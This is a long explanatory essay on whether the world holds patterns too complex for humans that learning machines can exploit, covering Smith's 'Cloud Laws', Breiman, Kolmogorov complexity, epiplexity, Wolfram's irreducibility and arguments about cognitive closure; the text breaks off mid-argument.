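# Whether the world contains regularities too complex for humans to grasp, and whether learning machines can exploit them

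## The claim and what it would mean for a pattern to be beyond us

Science looks for regularities, which are patterns in data that help predict new cases. The famous ones are short; Newton's second law fits on one line. Over the past quarter-century, some statisticians, computer scientists and essayists have argued that nature also holds regularities that are stable enough to be useful but too complex for people to grasp. These can be called high-complexity regularities, meaning that the shortest usable statement of each is too long for a person to hold in mind or work through. Computers that learn from examples do not need a short statement, so on this view they can exploit patterns that human science has missed. Critics reply variously that people with notation and computers have no such limit, that the supposed patterns are noise or artefacts of the data, or that someone will eventually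 translate them into ordinary scientific terms.

### Smith's argument

The economics writer Noah Smith, in *The Third Magic* (2023), sorted humanity's ways of learning about the world into three "magics". The first, history, is all knowledge that people record in language, including farming manuals. The second, science, finds general principles, so that someone who rolls balls down a ramp at home can learn the law that governs an artillery shell. This approach has mostly failed for language, economies and ecosystems. Smith proposed that machine learning is a third way of gaining power over the world, one that generalises from case to case without relying on a simple law.

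Smith's *A conversation with Claude* (2026) restates the argument in terms of compression. Physicists can compress conservation of momentum into a formula that is easy to pass on and use, but natural principles need not all fit in a few lines. Some patterns could be too complex for a person to hold in mind, or even to notice, and still be stable and useful. His best example is the large language model itself, which handles human language although nobody has managed to write down the laws of language. If materials science and biology contain similar patterns, he expects AI to find and apply them, but he doubts that it could explain them to us, any more than we could explain quantum mechanics to a dog.

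The argument is conditional, and Smith words it that way. Nature need not be compressible, but it does not follow that large parts of it are incompressible.

He also concedes that many complex exploitable regularities, which he calls Cloud Laws, may be "so fragile that they don't add much to technology" beyond what simple laws already give. He counts language models as an exception. Apart from them, the useful Cloud Laws might all concern complex systems such as bodies and societies, and AI might only double the power of natural science, in what he admits is a hand-waving sense of "double". Claude, in the same exchange, gave the reason for expecting fragility. Simple laws are simple partly because they hold across a vast range of conditions, while a pattern that depends on many particular circumstances may disappear when they change. This is plausible but doesn't always hold, since English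 spelling is full of exceptions and has barely changed in two centuries.

### Earlier and later versions

Smith followed the statistician Leo Breiman, who divided his profession into two cultures in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Both picture nature as a box that turns input variables x into responses y. Members of the data-modelling culture, 98% of statisticians by his estimate, assume a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear equation plus random noise, and estimate its coefficients. The algorithmic modellers, the other 2%, treat the inside as unknown and look only for a function f(x) that predicts y well. Breiman complained that the data modellers' conclusions were about their own equation, and might be wrong about nature if the equation was a poor model of it.

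Breiman's advice was "to go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". He thought that a model which predicted better would also give better information about the mechanism, whether or not anyone could read the model. Smith is therefore not quite accurate in citing him for the view that knowledge aims at control rather than understanding.

Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, was far less careful in *The End of Theory* (2008). He wrote that "correlation is enough" and that scientists with enough data could stop looking for models. He credited Peter Norvig, Google's research director, with the remark that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig replied in *All we want are the facts, ma'am* that he had never said this and disagreed with it. According to Norvig, Anderson told him he was "going for a reaction".

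Norvig gave his own view in 2009 in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, written with Halevy and Pereira. They contrasted the formula f = ma with an informal grammar of English that runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. They suggested that sciences that deal with people may have to accept complex theories instead of elegant ones, and should rely on large amounts of data. They did not propose abandoning theories altogether.

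The writer David Weinberger argued in the Berkman Klein Center's *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (2019), an excerpt from his book *Everyday Chaos*, that people must stop insisting on always understanding their world. Two years later, in Aeon's *Our world is a black box*, he argued that learning machines succeed because they work from particulars and skip the generalisations that people can grasp, and that their success reveals the world as "the real black box". Their success is not enough to support that conclusion. Good predictions mean that there is a pattern in a model's inputs, but they don't settle whether the pattern has a short form, since the training procedure never had to look for one.

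In a 2026 essay excerpted in Conffab's *Billion-Parameter Theories*, Sean Linehan argues that an adequate theory of a particular economy or climate will always be vast, perhaps billions of parameters long. A parameter is one adjustable number inside a trained model. Linehan adds that the architecture that learns such theories might itself be compact and universal. Guth, Karkada and Turnbull (2026) lend some support to this second claim by arguing that a scientific theory of deep learning, the method behind today's large models, is emerging, partly in the form of simple mathematical laws for large-scale quantities. If they are right, people could come to understand how networks learn and still have no short account of what a particular network has learned about, say, proteins.

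### Five ways to fall short of a pattern

Calling a pattern "beyond us" can mean that people fail to notice it, use it on a new case, state it, understand it, or verify that it holds.

Most people can recognise a friend's face across a street, in bad light, after a haircut, but they cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out from a crowd of similar people. They can notice the pattern, use it, and verify it by walking over, but they cannot state it. The physics colloquium *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* characterises AI as the study of such functions, which are easy for humans to compute but hard for them to describe in arithmetic.

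Handwritten digits show how long a written version of a pattern may get. Breiman describes a program by Amit and Geman that averages the outputs of over 1,000 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about small geometric features. It misread 0.7% of 50,000 test images, a rate he put close to the limits of human error. Six-year-olds can read digits too, so a pattern that lacks a short statement is not necessarily beyond human use.

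People can fail to notice a pattern that is easy to state. In blood tests from 345 liver patients, Breiman found that the severe cases fell into two groups, one with high scores on three of the tests and one with low scores. Finding these groups took a random forest, a computer method that grows many decision trees with some randomness in each and combines their votes.

Whether people can use a pattern depends heavily on their equipment. Nobody can hold a hundred decision trees in their head, and Breiman gave random forests an F for interpretability, but a clerk with a printout could run a new case through every tree and count the votes. A scaffolded human, meaning a person who works with notation, instruments, computers and colleagues, can use many patterns that an unaided brain cannot. Running a machine is one way of applying its generalisations, though, as Weinberger objects in his Aeon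 essay, people usually have no other way.

Understanding a pattern, in Smith's sense, means deriving from it a simple principle that works elsewhere, as Newton's laws work for planets and for artillery shells. Verification requires much less, since someone who cannot interpret a model at all can still compare its predictions with what happened.

The dog comparison obscures these distinctions. Unlike a dog, which cannot test a prediction of quantum mechanics, a person can test a machine's prediction about a protein or a storm. The version of Smith's claim worth taking seriously is therefore narrower than the comparison suggests. It is that people may be unable to state and understand some patterns but still use them, with machines, and check that they hold.

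### Prediction and intervention

A pattern can predict an outcome without giving us a way to change it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up will not prevent the storm. Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the probability of Y among cases where X happens to have a certain value, and P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y when somebody sets X to that value. A model trained on records of what happened estimates the first. Estimating the second generally requires experiments or some knowledge of causes.

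In *The Third Magic*, Smith moves from prediction to control in a single phrase, writing that macroeconomics might become something people can anticipate, "and therefore, something we can control". Both language models that he later invited to comment questioned this step. GPT-5, whose remarks he appended to a 2025 repost, drew the distinction in the notation above. Claude objected in the 2026 conversation that a model which predicts from satellite images where neighbourhoods will grow cannot identify an intervention that would make them grow.

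David Cox had raised this issue in 2001, in comments printed with Breiman's paper. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box may be the better choice when new cases closely resemble the old, as in short-term economic forecasting or real-time flood forecasting. But he also asked how cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors cut the medical use of X-rays by 10%, when the available data come from a world where they haven't made that cut. Bradley Efron, another commentator, remarked that the post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, while most statistical surveys are ultimately meant to identify causes.

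None of this means that control requires human understanding. A machine that can run experiments, setting X and recording Y, can learn P(Y | do(X)) directly. Most of Smith's examples of black-box prediction don't include such experiments.

### How a machine learns from examples

A programmer writing a traditional program to read handwritten digits would specify rules, such as that an 8 is a smaller circle on top of a larger one. Real handwriting constantly departs from such rules. Weinberger's Aeon essay explains that in machine learning, developers instead supply thousands of images, each labelled with the right digit, and leave the program to find statistical relationships among the pixels.

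The model is a function f(x; θ), where x is the list of pixel values and θ the list of parameters. In a neural network the parameters start out more or less random and the first guesses are worthless. A loss function L assigns a penalty to each guess, large for a bad one. Training looks for parameters that make the average penalty over the N examples small:

(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

The computer works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the penalty. It adjusts them all slightly, takes more examples and repeats, often millions of times.

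A low penalty on those N examples is weak evidence that the model will predict new cases well. A table that stores every training image beside its label would score perfectly but could not label a new image. Overfitting is the common, milder form of this failure, in which the model fits accidents of its training cases along with the pattern and so does worse on new ones. The goal is a low expected loss on new cases, E[L(Y, f(X))]. Researchers can't calculate this exactly, but they can estimate it from held-out data, which are cases they keep back from training and use only to measure prediction.

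Two projects from Breiman's years as a consultant illustrate the procedure. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead. Breiman and his colleagues had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They built their equations on the first five years and tested them on the last two. The equations gave too many false alarms, and the project failed. The agency also wanted to detect chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra, which record the fragments a molecule breaks into. From 30,000 known compounds, Breiman's team chose 25,000 at random for training and kept the other 5,000 for testing. A decision tree that drew on 1,500 yes–no questions was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

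The ozone test was the harsher kind of test because it checked whether the pattern would last into later years, while a random split only checks whether it holds for more compounds from the same collection. A model that easily passed a random split can still fail badly under distribution shift, a change between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in, and Smith's fragile Cloud Laws would break under such a change.

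Even a perfect model makes mistakes. For squared error the arithmetic is exact:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(f\*(X) − f(X))²] + E[Var(Y | X)]

Here f\*(x) is the average outcome over all cases with inputs x, which is the best prediction anyone could make from them. A better model shrinks the first term on the right. The second term is the irreducible error, the part of an outcome that no predictor can foresee from the given inputs. It is irreducible only for those inputs, because, as Breiman notes, what statisticians call noise is often the effect of unmeasured variables, and measuring one of them can turn some of the noise into pattern.

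When a simple formula predicts imperfectly, the remaining error may be irreducible, or it may come from a complex regularity that nobody has found. Only a better prediction on held-out data can show that some of the error came from a regularity, and failing to predict better does not prove that the error is irreducible. When Breiman compared single decision trees with forests, the forest cut the error on a set of letter images from 12.4% to 3.4%, so most of the single tree's error was not noise. On diabetes records the error fell from 25.3% to 24.2%. Perhaps the eight measurements in those records cannot support a better prediction, or perhaps both methods missed something.

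### Where a machine's advantage may come from

When a machine predicts better than people or their best formula, the reason may simply be that it learned from more data. Few chemists have studied 25,000 spectra along with the correct answers. A chemist who had, or a simple formula fitted to all of them, might do as well as the tree.

A pattern might also be beyond us because we search too slowly to find it. Breiman gives the example of choosing the best five-variable equation from 30 variables. There are about 140,000 combinations, too many for a person to try with a pencil but not for a computer. Yet the winner is an equation with five terms, which a person can read without the computer.

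The advantage may also rest on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer only because of how people collected the data. If a laboratory had run most of its chlorine compounds on one slightly miscalibrated instrument, a model could score well by detecting that instrument. Held-out spectra from the same laboratory would have the same flaw, so the test score would stay high until somebody tried spectra from elsewhere.

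A complex model has likely found a real, highly complex regularity if simple models given the same data and search effort do worse, and still do worse on newly gathered cases. The model's size is poor evidence by itself. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, from different random starting values, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, so much of each solution reflects its starting values. Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. If so, a network with a billion parameters may encode a fairly simple pattern.

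Breiman's analysis of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 measurements each, shows how the sorting might go. A forecast that everyone survives would be wrong for 20.6% of them. Using all 19 measurements, logistic regression, a standard and readable method, had a held-out error of 17.4%, while a random forest, which is not readable, had 12.3%. The forest also singled out two nearly interchangeable measurements that the regression had not, and a regression on one of these alone brought the error down to 15.7%. A forest restricted to a single one of them reached 14.3%, and a forest with one input amounts to a list of ranges short enough for a doctor to consult. These figures slightly understate the short models' errors, since the forest used data from all the patients to pick out the measurements. Taken at face value, they leave a gap of two percentage points, or about three patients, between the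 one-measurement forest and the full one for a more complicated pattern to explain.

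## What mathematics says about patterns that some observers can use and others cannot

To say that some patterns are too long for people to hold, we need a measure of length, and mathematicians have had one since the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A million digits that alternate 0101… have a tiny K, because "print 01 half a million times" produces them. The first million binary digits of π look random, but they also have a tiny K because a short program can compute them. K(x) depends on the programming language, but switching from one language to another changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, however long x is.

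### Length, pattern and noise

Most strings cannot be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

A string that no shorter program can produce has no usable pattern. Suppose a rule correctly guessed each next bit of a million-bit string 60% of the time. A standard coding method, which uses fewer bits for expected symbols, could then store the string in about 971,000 bits. If the rule itself took less than 29,000 bits to write down, the rule and the code together would make a program shorter than the string, so the string would be compressible. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that mathematicians arrived at the same definition of a random infinite sequence from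 several directions, including incompressibility and the requirement that no gambler could profit by betting on the bits.

"Incompressible regularity" is therefore a contradiction in terms. Smith writes about compression, but his claim requires a pattern that compresses the data and is still too long for anyone to hold in mind. A pattern of ten million bits, for example, might account for a good part of a trillion bits of observations, which would be excellent compression.

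A two-part code separates the pattern from the rest. It describes a dataset x by first writing down a model H and then whatever the model leaves open:

L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ]

L(H) is the length of the model in bits. The other term is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the probabilities the model assigns. For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the model is a single number and the remaining noise takes about 469,000 bits.

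A longer model shortens the total description of the data only when it saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds in its own length. If a model is ten million bits longer than another and saves a hundredth of a bit per case, it breaks even after a billion cases. With fewer cases, the shorter model gives the shorter total description, and the complicated pattern is encoded as noise. An astronomer with a few thousand sightings could not have justified a million-bit theory, however good it was. Known laws may therefore be short partly because the datasets behind them were small.

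### Short programs with unpredictable output

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random key of k bits into a much longer output of n bits, which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses by more than a negligible margin. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that efficient algorithms can distinguish a program's output from coin tosses exactly when they can predict its next bit better than chance. Finzi and colleagues give the everyday example of Jax, a numerical computing library that makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key.

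A billion bits of output from a cryptographic pseudorandom generator have very low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program and the key reproduce them all. Anyone with the key can predict every bit, while everyone else, human or machine, can only guess. If such generators exist, then some observers can use patterns that others cannot.

Nobody has proved that there are patterns some observers can use and others cannot. A proof would have to show that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and it would also settle the P versus NP problem. Zhang (2026) warns in *What AI Cannot Solve* that the assumptions behind particular ciphers are increasingly in doubt now that AI has helped find weaknesses in some real designs.

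Pseudorandomness gives little support to Smith's claim. The hidden pattern is short, and the only difference between the observers is whether they have the key. A bigger network with more data would not uncover the pattern.

### Usable information

Claude Shannon's classical measure of information ignores such differences between observers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. By Shannon's measure they carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power would decrypt them. An actual eavesdropper learns next to nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of permitted predictors:

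H_V(Y|X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f\[x\](y) that any predictor f in V achieves

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here f\[x\](y) is the probability that f assigns to the true outcome y after seeing x. The penalty for a forecast is near zero when this probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that predictors of the stated kind can achieve without the input. The usable information I_V is the number of bits by which the input reduces that average.

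If V contains every possible function, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only straight-line predictions with a fixed amount of bell-curve noise, I_V reduces to a version of R², the share of variance explained. Between these extremes, unlike Shannon's measure, I_V can increase through computation, as when decryption creates usable information for the eavesdropper. It can also depend on which variable is used to predict the other. For a one-way function h, an efficient predictor gets far more information about h(X) from X than about X from h(X).

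Usable information also has a practical advantage over Shannon information, which is hard to estimate when the inputs have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of I_V from N samples is close to the true value with high probability, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The guarantee weakens as V gets richer, because a rich enough family can fit the chance patterns in any sample.

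Finzi and colleagues object that V limits what a predictor may compute but doesn't account for the computation needed to find that predictor. Realistic training may never find the best predictor in V.

### Four small worlds

Four artificial examples show what these measures can and cannot distinguish. In each, the input is a row of switches that are on or off at random, and the output Y is 0 or 1 with equal odds, so the best forecast without the input has an average log loss of 1 bit. A linear predictor here is one that adds up a weight for each switch and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total into a probability.

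**The copied switch.** There are 30 switches, and Y is 1 when switch 7 is on and 0 when it is off. Anyone who tabulates Y against each switch will see this. Linear predictors can recover the full bit of information about Y.

In the **hidden parity** example, there are again 30 switches, and Y is 1 when an odd number of five particular switches are on. Specifying which five takes about 17 bits. But no single switch gives any information about Y, and neither do any four of the five together.

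For linear predictors, the switches provide exactly zero usable information. With all weights at zero, the predictor always answers 50% and has a loss of 1 bit. Because Y is uncorrelated with every switch, no small change to the weights lowers this loss, and because the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, no large change does either. For a family of predictors that contains the parity function, the same switches provide 1 bit of usable information.

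A computer programmed to look for the right kind of rule can find it easily. There are 142,506 ways to pick five switches from 30, and each wrong choice has a one-in-two chance of fitting any given example. After 30 examples, the chance that even one wrong choice still fits them all is about one in 7,500. The search is easy even when the parity can involve any number of switches, because each example gives one equation in 30 unknowns, and a few more than 30 equations are enough to find the rule.

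Noise ruins this method. If a tenth of the outputs are wrong, a combination of 15 equations is right only 51.8% of the time. Long parities are so hard to learn from noisy data that cryptographers have designed schemes around the problem. Parities can also be hard to learn with little memory. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Raz showing that a learner needs exponentially many random examples if its memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of switches. But anyone who is told the answer can write it on a slip of paper and use it.

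**The random table.** Twenty switches have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings, and a coin toss has fixed Y for each one. The shortest description of this function is almost certainly the table itself, which takes about a million bits. Someone who has seen half the settings can recite Y for those but will be right only half the time on the others, so the table is not a regularity. Yet I_V is 1 bit for any family that contains the table, which illustrates the objection that Finzi and colleagues raise.

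**The million pushes.** This world has 1,048,576 switches. For each one, a coin toss decides whether "on" pushes Y up and "off" pushes it down, or the reverse. Y is 1 when the pushes add up to more than zero. Stating this function takes one bit per switch, the same total as the random table, but here every example gives a little evidence about every switch.

A simple learner can compare how often Y was 1 with each switch on and with it off, and use the difference as that switch's weight. It predicts about 71% of new cases correctly after seeing as many examples as there are switches, 88% after ten times as many, and 96% after a hundred times as many. Somebody watching a single switch would notice nothing, because flipping it changes the chance that Y is 1 by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Memorising a hundred of the pushes would let a person predict Y correctly 50.3% of the time,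 and no other hundred-bit summary would do much better.

| World | Bits needed to state it | Usable information for linear predictors | Do examples help with new cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied switch | a handful | 1 bit | yes, after a few |
| Hidden parity | about 17 | 0 bits | yes, if the search covers parities |
| Random table | about a million | almost 0 bits | no |
| Million pushes | about a million | 1 bit | yes, gradually |

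Only the million pushes give the kind of function Smith's claim requires, one that is long, has no good short substitute, and still applies to cases outside the sample. The copied switch is ordinary science, and the parity, though hidden, becomes ordinary science once someone finds it.

The million pushes are still a simple example. "Add up the pushes" fully describes the kind of function it is, and a child can follow it. Only the list of pushes is too long to remember. If nature's long regularities are all like this, people could understand their form and leave the contents to a machine.

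### Structure for a predictor with limited time

Finzi and colleagues try to measure how much pattern a dataset offers to a predictor with a limited computing budget. They take the two-part code and add a time limit. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within T steps, let P\* be the one with the smallest total

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

where |P| is the program's length. They call the length of P\* the *epiplexity* of the data, S_T(X), and the remaining cost the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X). Epiplexity counts the structure that pays for itself within the budget, and the entropy counts everything that still looks random.

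Fair coin tosses have maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity, while an endless 0101… sequence has almost none of either. When only efficient programs are allowed, n bits of pseudorandom output provably have nearly n bits of entropy and nearly constant epiplexity, although the output's Shannon entropy is only k bits, the length of the key. This fits the intuition that there is nothing to learn from encrypted text.

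They also prove that, if one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows without limit as the data get longer. But they can guarantee only logarithmic growth, so doubling the length of the data raises the guaranteed minimum by a fixed few bits at most. They concede that this growth is "very modest" and far below what they see in some natural data.

A simple process can require a complicated predictor. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, whose writer can choose the murderer first and scatter clues afterwards, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason backwards from the clues. They built a mathematical version with elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of black and white cells updated step by step by a fixed rule, which sets a cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran rule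 30, one of 256 such rules, for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from a neural network that had to predict the result. The network learned to predict as well as anyone could without the hidden cells. The program that generated the data did no backward reasoning, but the computation the network needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and its estimated epiplexity also grew.

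A second experiment, using Rule 54, had a contrasting result. This rule produces moving shapes that collide and interact. Some networks were trained to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly, and others to write out every fourth row on the way. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity at first rose as computing power increased, probably because they were learning more and more shapes and collisions. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned just to apply the rule.

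In that experiment, the long description substituted for computing power, and a predictor with enough power to run the short rule did not need it. So the same pattern can require a long description for one observer and a short one for another with more computing power. Finding a great deal of structure in a trained network therefore does not show that the world behind its data lacks a short law. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about natural data, which a direct simulation of basic physics might in principle reproduce from a much shorter program. They expect that no physically possible observer could carry out that computation.

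### Reading structure off a training curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. Counting a network's parameters would greatly overstate what it has learned, especially for a big network trained on little data. Their simpler method uses the training curve instead. Before the network trains on each new example, they record its prediction cost. Afterwards they add up how far each of these costs lies above the cost for the finished network:

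|P| ≈ Σ (cost of example i when first seen − cost of example i for the final network)

On a graph, this is the area between the falling curve and its final level. The area is zero for random data, because the curve never falls, and small for simple data, because the curve drops at once. It is large only if the curve keeps falling for a long time. The authors admit that this is a heuristic. Their more rigorous method trains a second network on examples generated by the first and counts the bits needed to steer the second network. That takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods mostly agree on which datasets hold more structure.

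Networks had different training curves on three cellular automata when they had to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. With rule 15, which only makes repeating patterns, training finished almost immediately. With rule 30, the networks made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are eight bits long, so the length of a law is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from its consequences.

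The order of the data also matters. The researchers trained networks on chess games, giving either the moves first or the final position first. Working out the final position from the moves is easy, but guessing the moves from the position is hard. The hard order left more entropy and produced more epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had learned in the hard order were much better at judging which side had the better position, but solved chess puzzles only about as well as the others.

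Among larger collections, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small grey-scale photographs. In all three, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information. In the photographs, more than 99% of the information was random detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel.

The authors also extrapolate to a trillion tokens, the word fragments or pixels that a network reads one at a time. With unlimited computing, their formula for the epiplexity of D tokens is

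S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1 − β)

where β and D₀ describe how quickly the prediction cost falls with more data. For text, their values of β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion give roughly 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. The values for raw images of 32 by 32 pixels give about 5 billion bits. These figures come from the cruder method and are probably several times too high, but even a tenth of 11 gigabytes is far more than anyone could memorise.

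That partly supports Smith's favourite example, language. Epiplexity measures the total amount a network has learned, so a high value could come from one intricate pattern or from many millions of names, dates and spelling rules that a child could learn one at a time. Only the intricate pattern would be hard to grasp in Smith's sense.

### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, raised a different obstacle: even a short law can take a lot of work to apply. An idealised planet's orbit has a formula that gives the position in a thousand years as easily as tomorrow's. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible when nobody can predict it without going through almost as many steps as the system itself takes. Knowing the rules and the exact starting conditions would not remove this obstacle, whereas forecasts of chaotic systems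 fail because nobody knows the starting conditions exactly. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) defines the idea formally and proves that, for any system that meets the definition, no computation of the nth state is faster than simulation.

Wolfram's favourite candidate is rule 30. At each step, if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. Starting from a single black cell, the column down the middle looks like a series of coin tosses. Of its first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black, well within the range expected from a fair coin. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered a prize for proving or disproving the conjecture that the work of computing the column's nth cell must grow at least in proportion to n.

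Wolfram's general argument rests on the claim that almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other system's. He calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence, and concludes from it that no predictor can count on working out what such a system will do faster than the system does it. The principle has not been proved. Even if someone proved that one system has no general shortcut, shortcuts might still exist for the starting conditions that actually occur.

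Where a process is computationally irreducible, machines can't shortcut it any more than people can. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* makes this point and reports an experiment. He trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then tested whether it could continue patterns 64 cells wide. It got the simple stretches right but the complicated ones only vaguely right. This illustrates what he expects, although the failure of one modest network is weak evidence that no shortcut exists. A computer can still run the simulation faster than a person could, but doing so doesn't require finding a hidden pattern.

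Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that someone can predict with limited effort. In his view, science works within these pockets. A network trained on molecules might find some that people have missed, since human perception developed around everyday sights and sounds. He thinks a suitable picture would then quite likely make the pattern obvious to people too, though he lists ways this could fail.

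Wolfram had noticed earlier, in *A New Kind of Science*, that nearly all human methods of analysis detect repetition, some also detect nesting, and almost none detect anything more complex. He thought this might be because hardly any other regularities are both common in nature and quick to recognise, or because people keep inventing methods that resemble their own eyesight. Smith's claim is much more promising if the second explanation is right.

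Israeli and Goldenfeld give the best-worked examples of such pockets in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and looked for a new rule that predicted the coarse cells correctly from any starting row. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. Rule 146, for instance, looks random up close. But if a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128. Under that rule, a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink from the edges.

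These results are less decisive than they look. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule the authors knew to be provably irreducible, and the predictable coarse version they found for it is trivial because it tracks a five-cell pattern that the rule never produces, so it goes blank after one step. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 30 was among the 16 rules for which they found no coarse version, perhaps only because they ran out of computing power.

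Chaotic systems are a similar case. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of moving air, and asked it to predict the state so far ahead that knowing the starting point no longer helped. The language model could not predict where the system would be, but it learned the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time and how often it visits each part. That shape is hard to see in the equations, and people discovered it by running them on computers.

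### What the theory leaves open

Given these results, it is coherent to say that a pattern exists for one observer but not for another, and that a learnable pattern can be far too long to hold in mind. The results give no reason to think that alloys, cells or economies are like the example of the million pushes. The proofs concern artificial functions or rest on conjectures about one-way functions, and the measured epiplexities depend on the networks and compute budgets used to measure them.

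A proof could not settle the matter for a particular set of observations either. No program can compute K(x) for every x because, as Zhang explains, a shorter candidate program might still be running, and waiting longer does not always reveal whether it will ever produce x. Gregory Chaitin proved a stronger result in 1974. For any fixed system of axioms, there is a number L such that no proof within the system can show that any particular string has complexity above L. Finzi and colleagues put L at often no more than a few thousand bits, while today's large models store terabytes. Proof therefore cannot rule out a short law behind a given body of data, so researchers can test Smith's claim only by comparing the short and long models that people have found.

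## Philosophical arguments about the limits of human understanding

Mathematics shows that a pattern can be usable for one observer and not for another, but it doesn't establish which patterns humans can use. Philosophers were arguing about that long before anyone trained a large neural network. Those who believe in permanent limits argue mainly from biology, and their opponents argue mainly from the theory of computation and the history of science.

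### Problems, mysteries and closed minds

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides questions about nature into problems, which are within the reach of human minds, and mysteries, which are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable us to grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he sees no reason why our mental abilities should not have similar limits. Rats, for example, never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, because they lack the concept. Chomsky repeated in 2020 that mysteries are relative to a species, so an intelligence built differently from ours might find our mysteries easy.

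Chomsky's main historical example is gravity. For Galileo and his successors, understanding a phenomenon meant seeing how a craftsman could build a machine that produced it, with parts pushing on parts. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself called an absurdity. Chomsky argues that physicists never removed the absurdity but got used to it, and lowered their goal from an intelligible world to intelligible theories about the world. If he is right, a law short enough to fit on one line can describe something that nobody understands in the older sense.

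The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the term *epistemic boundedness* for the thesis that the mind's structure limits which problems people can solve and therefore what they can know. Fodor (1983) thought that any finite mind must have such limits, which would mean that artificial minds have them too. His case is weaker for concepts that people borrow from others. Most people who use the word "electron" rely on physicists and instruments for its meaning, and it is hard to say in advance how much a species can come to understand in this way.

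Colin McGinn gave the standard definition of cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property or an understanding of that theory. Electrons are real even though monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron.

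McGinn argues that humans cannot understand whatever property of the brain accounts for consciousness. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. The senses show us the brain as an object in space, and no spatial feature seems able to explain an experience. We could still infer a hidden property from what we observe, but McGinn thinks such inferences only yield concepts of the same kind as those we use for what we observe, as when people arrived at the idea of molecules by imagining very small objects. This last step is the weakest, because quantum physicists reached concepts quite unlike anything they had seen.

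Cognitive closure also differs from the limit Smith describes. McGinn notes that properties we cannot grasp may be simple, and that bigger frontal lobes would not help our descendants understand consciousness if they still formed concepts as we do. Smith's patterns are too long for us, so a bigger memory would help. Even a proof that humans can never explain consciousness would therefore give no reason to expect hidden patterns in alloys.

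### The dog and quantum mechanics

Smith's comparison with a dog has a close relative in the astrophysicist Martin Rees's remark that chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory and that we may have similar limits. Written out in full, and extended to machines, the argument goes like this:

1. A dog cannot understand quantum mechanics, however long anyone trains it.
2. The reason is that its brain is a finite organ that evolved for survival and not for physics.
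3. The human brain is also a finite organ that evolved for survival.
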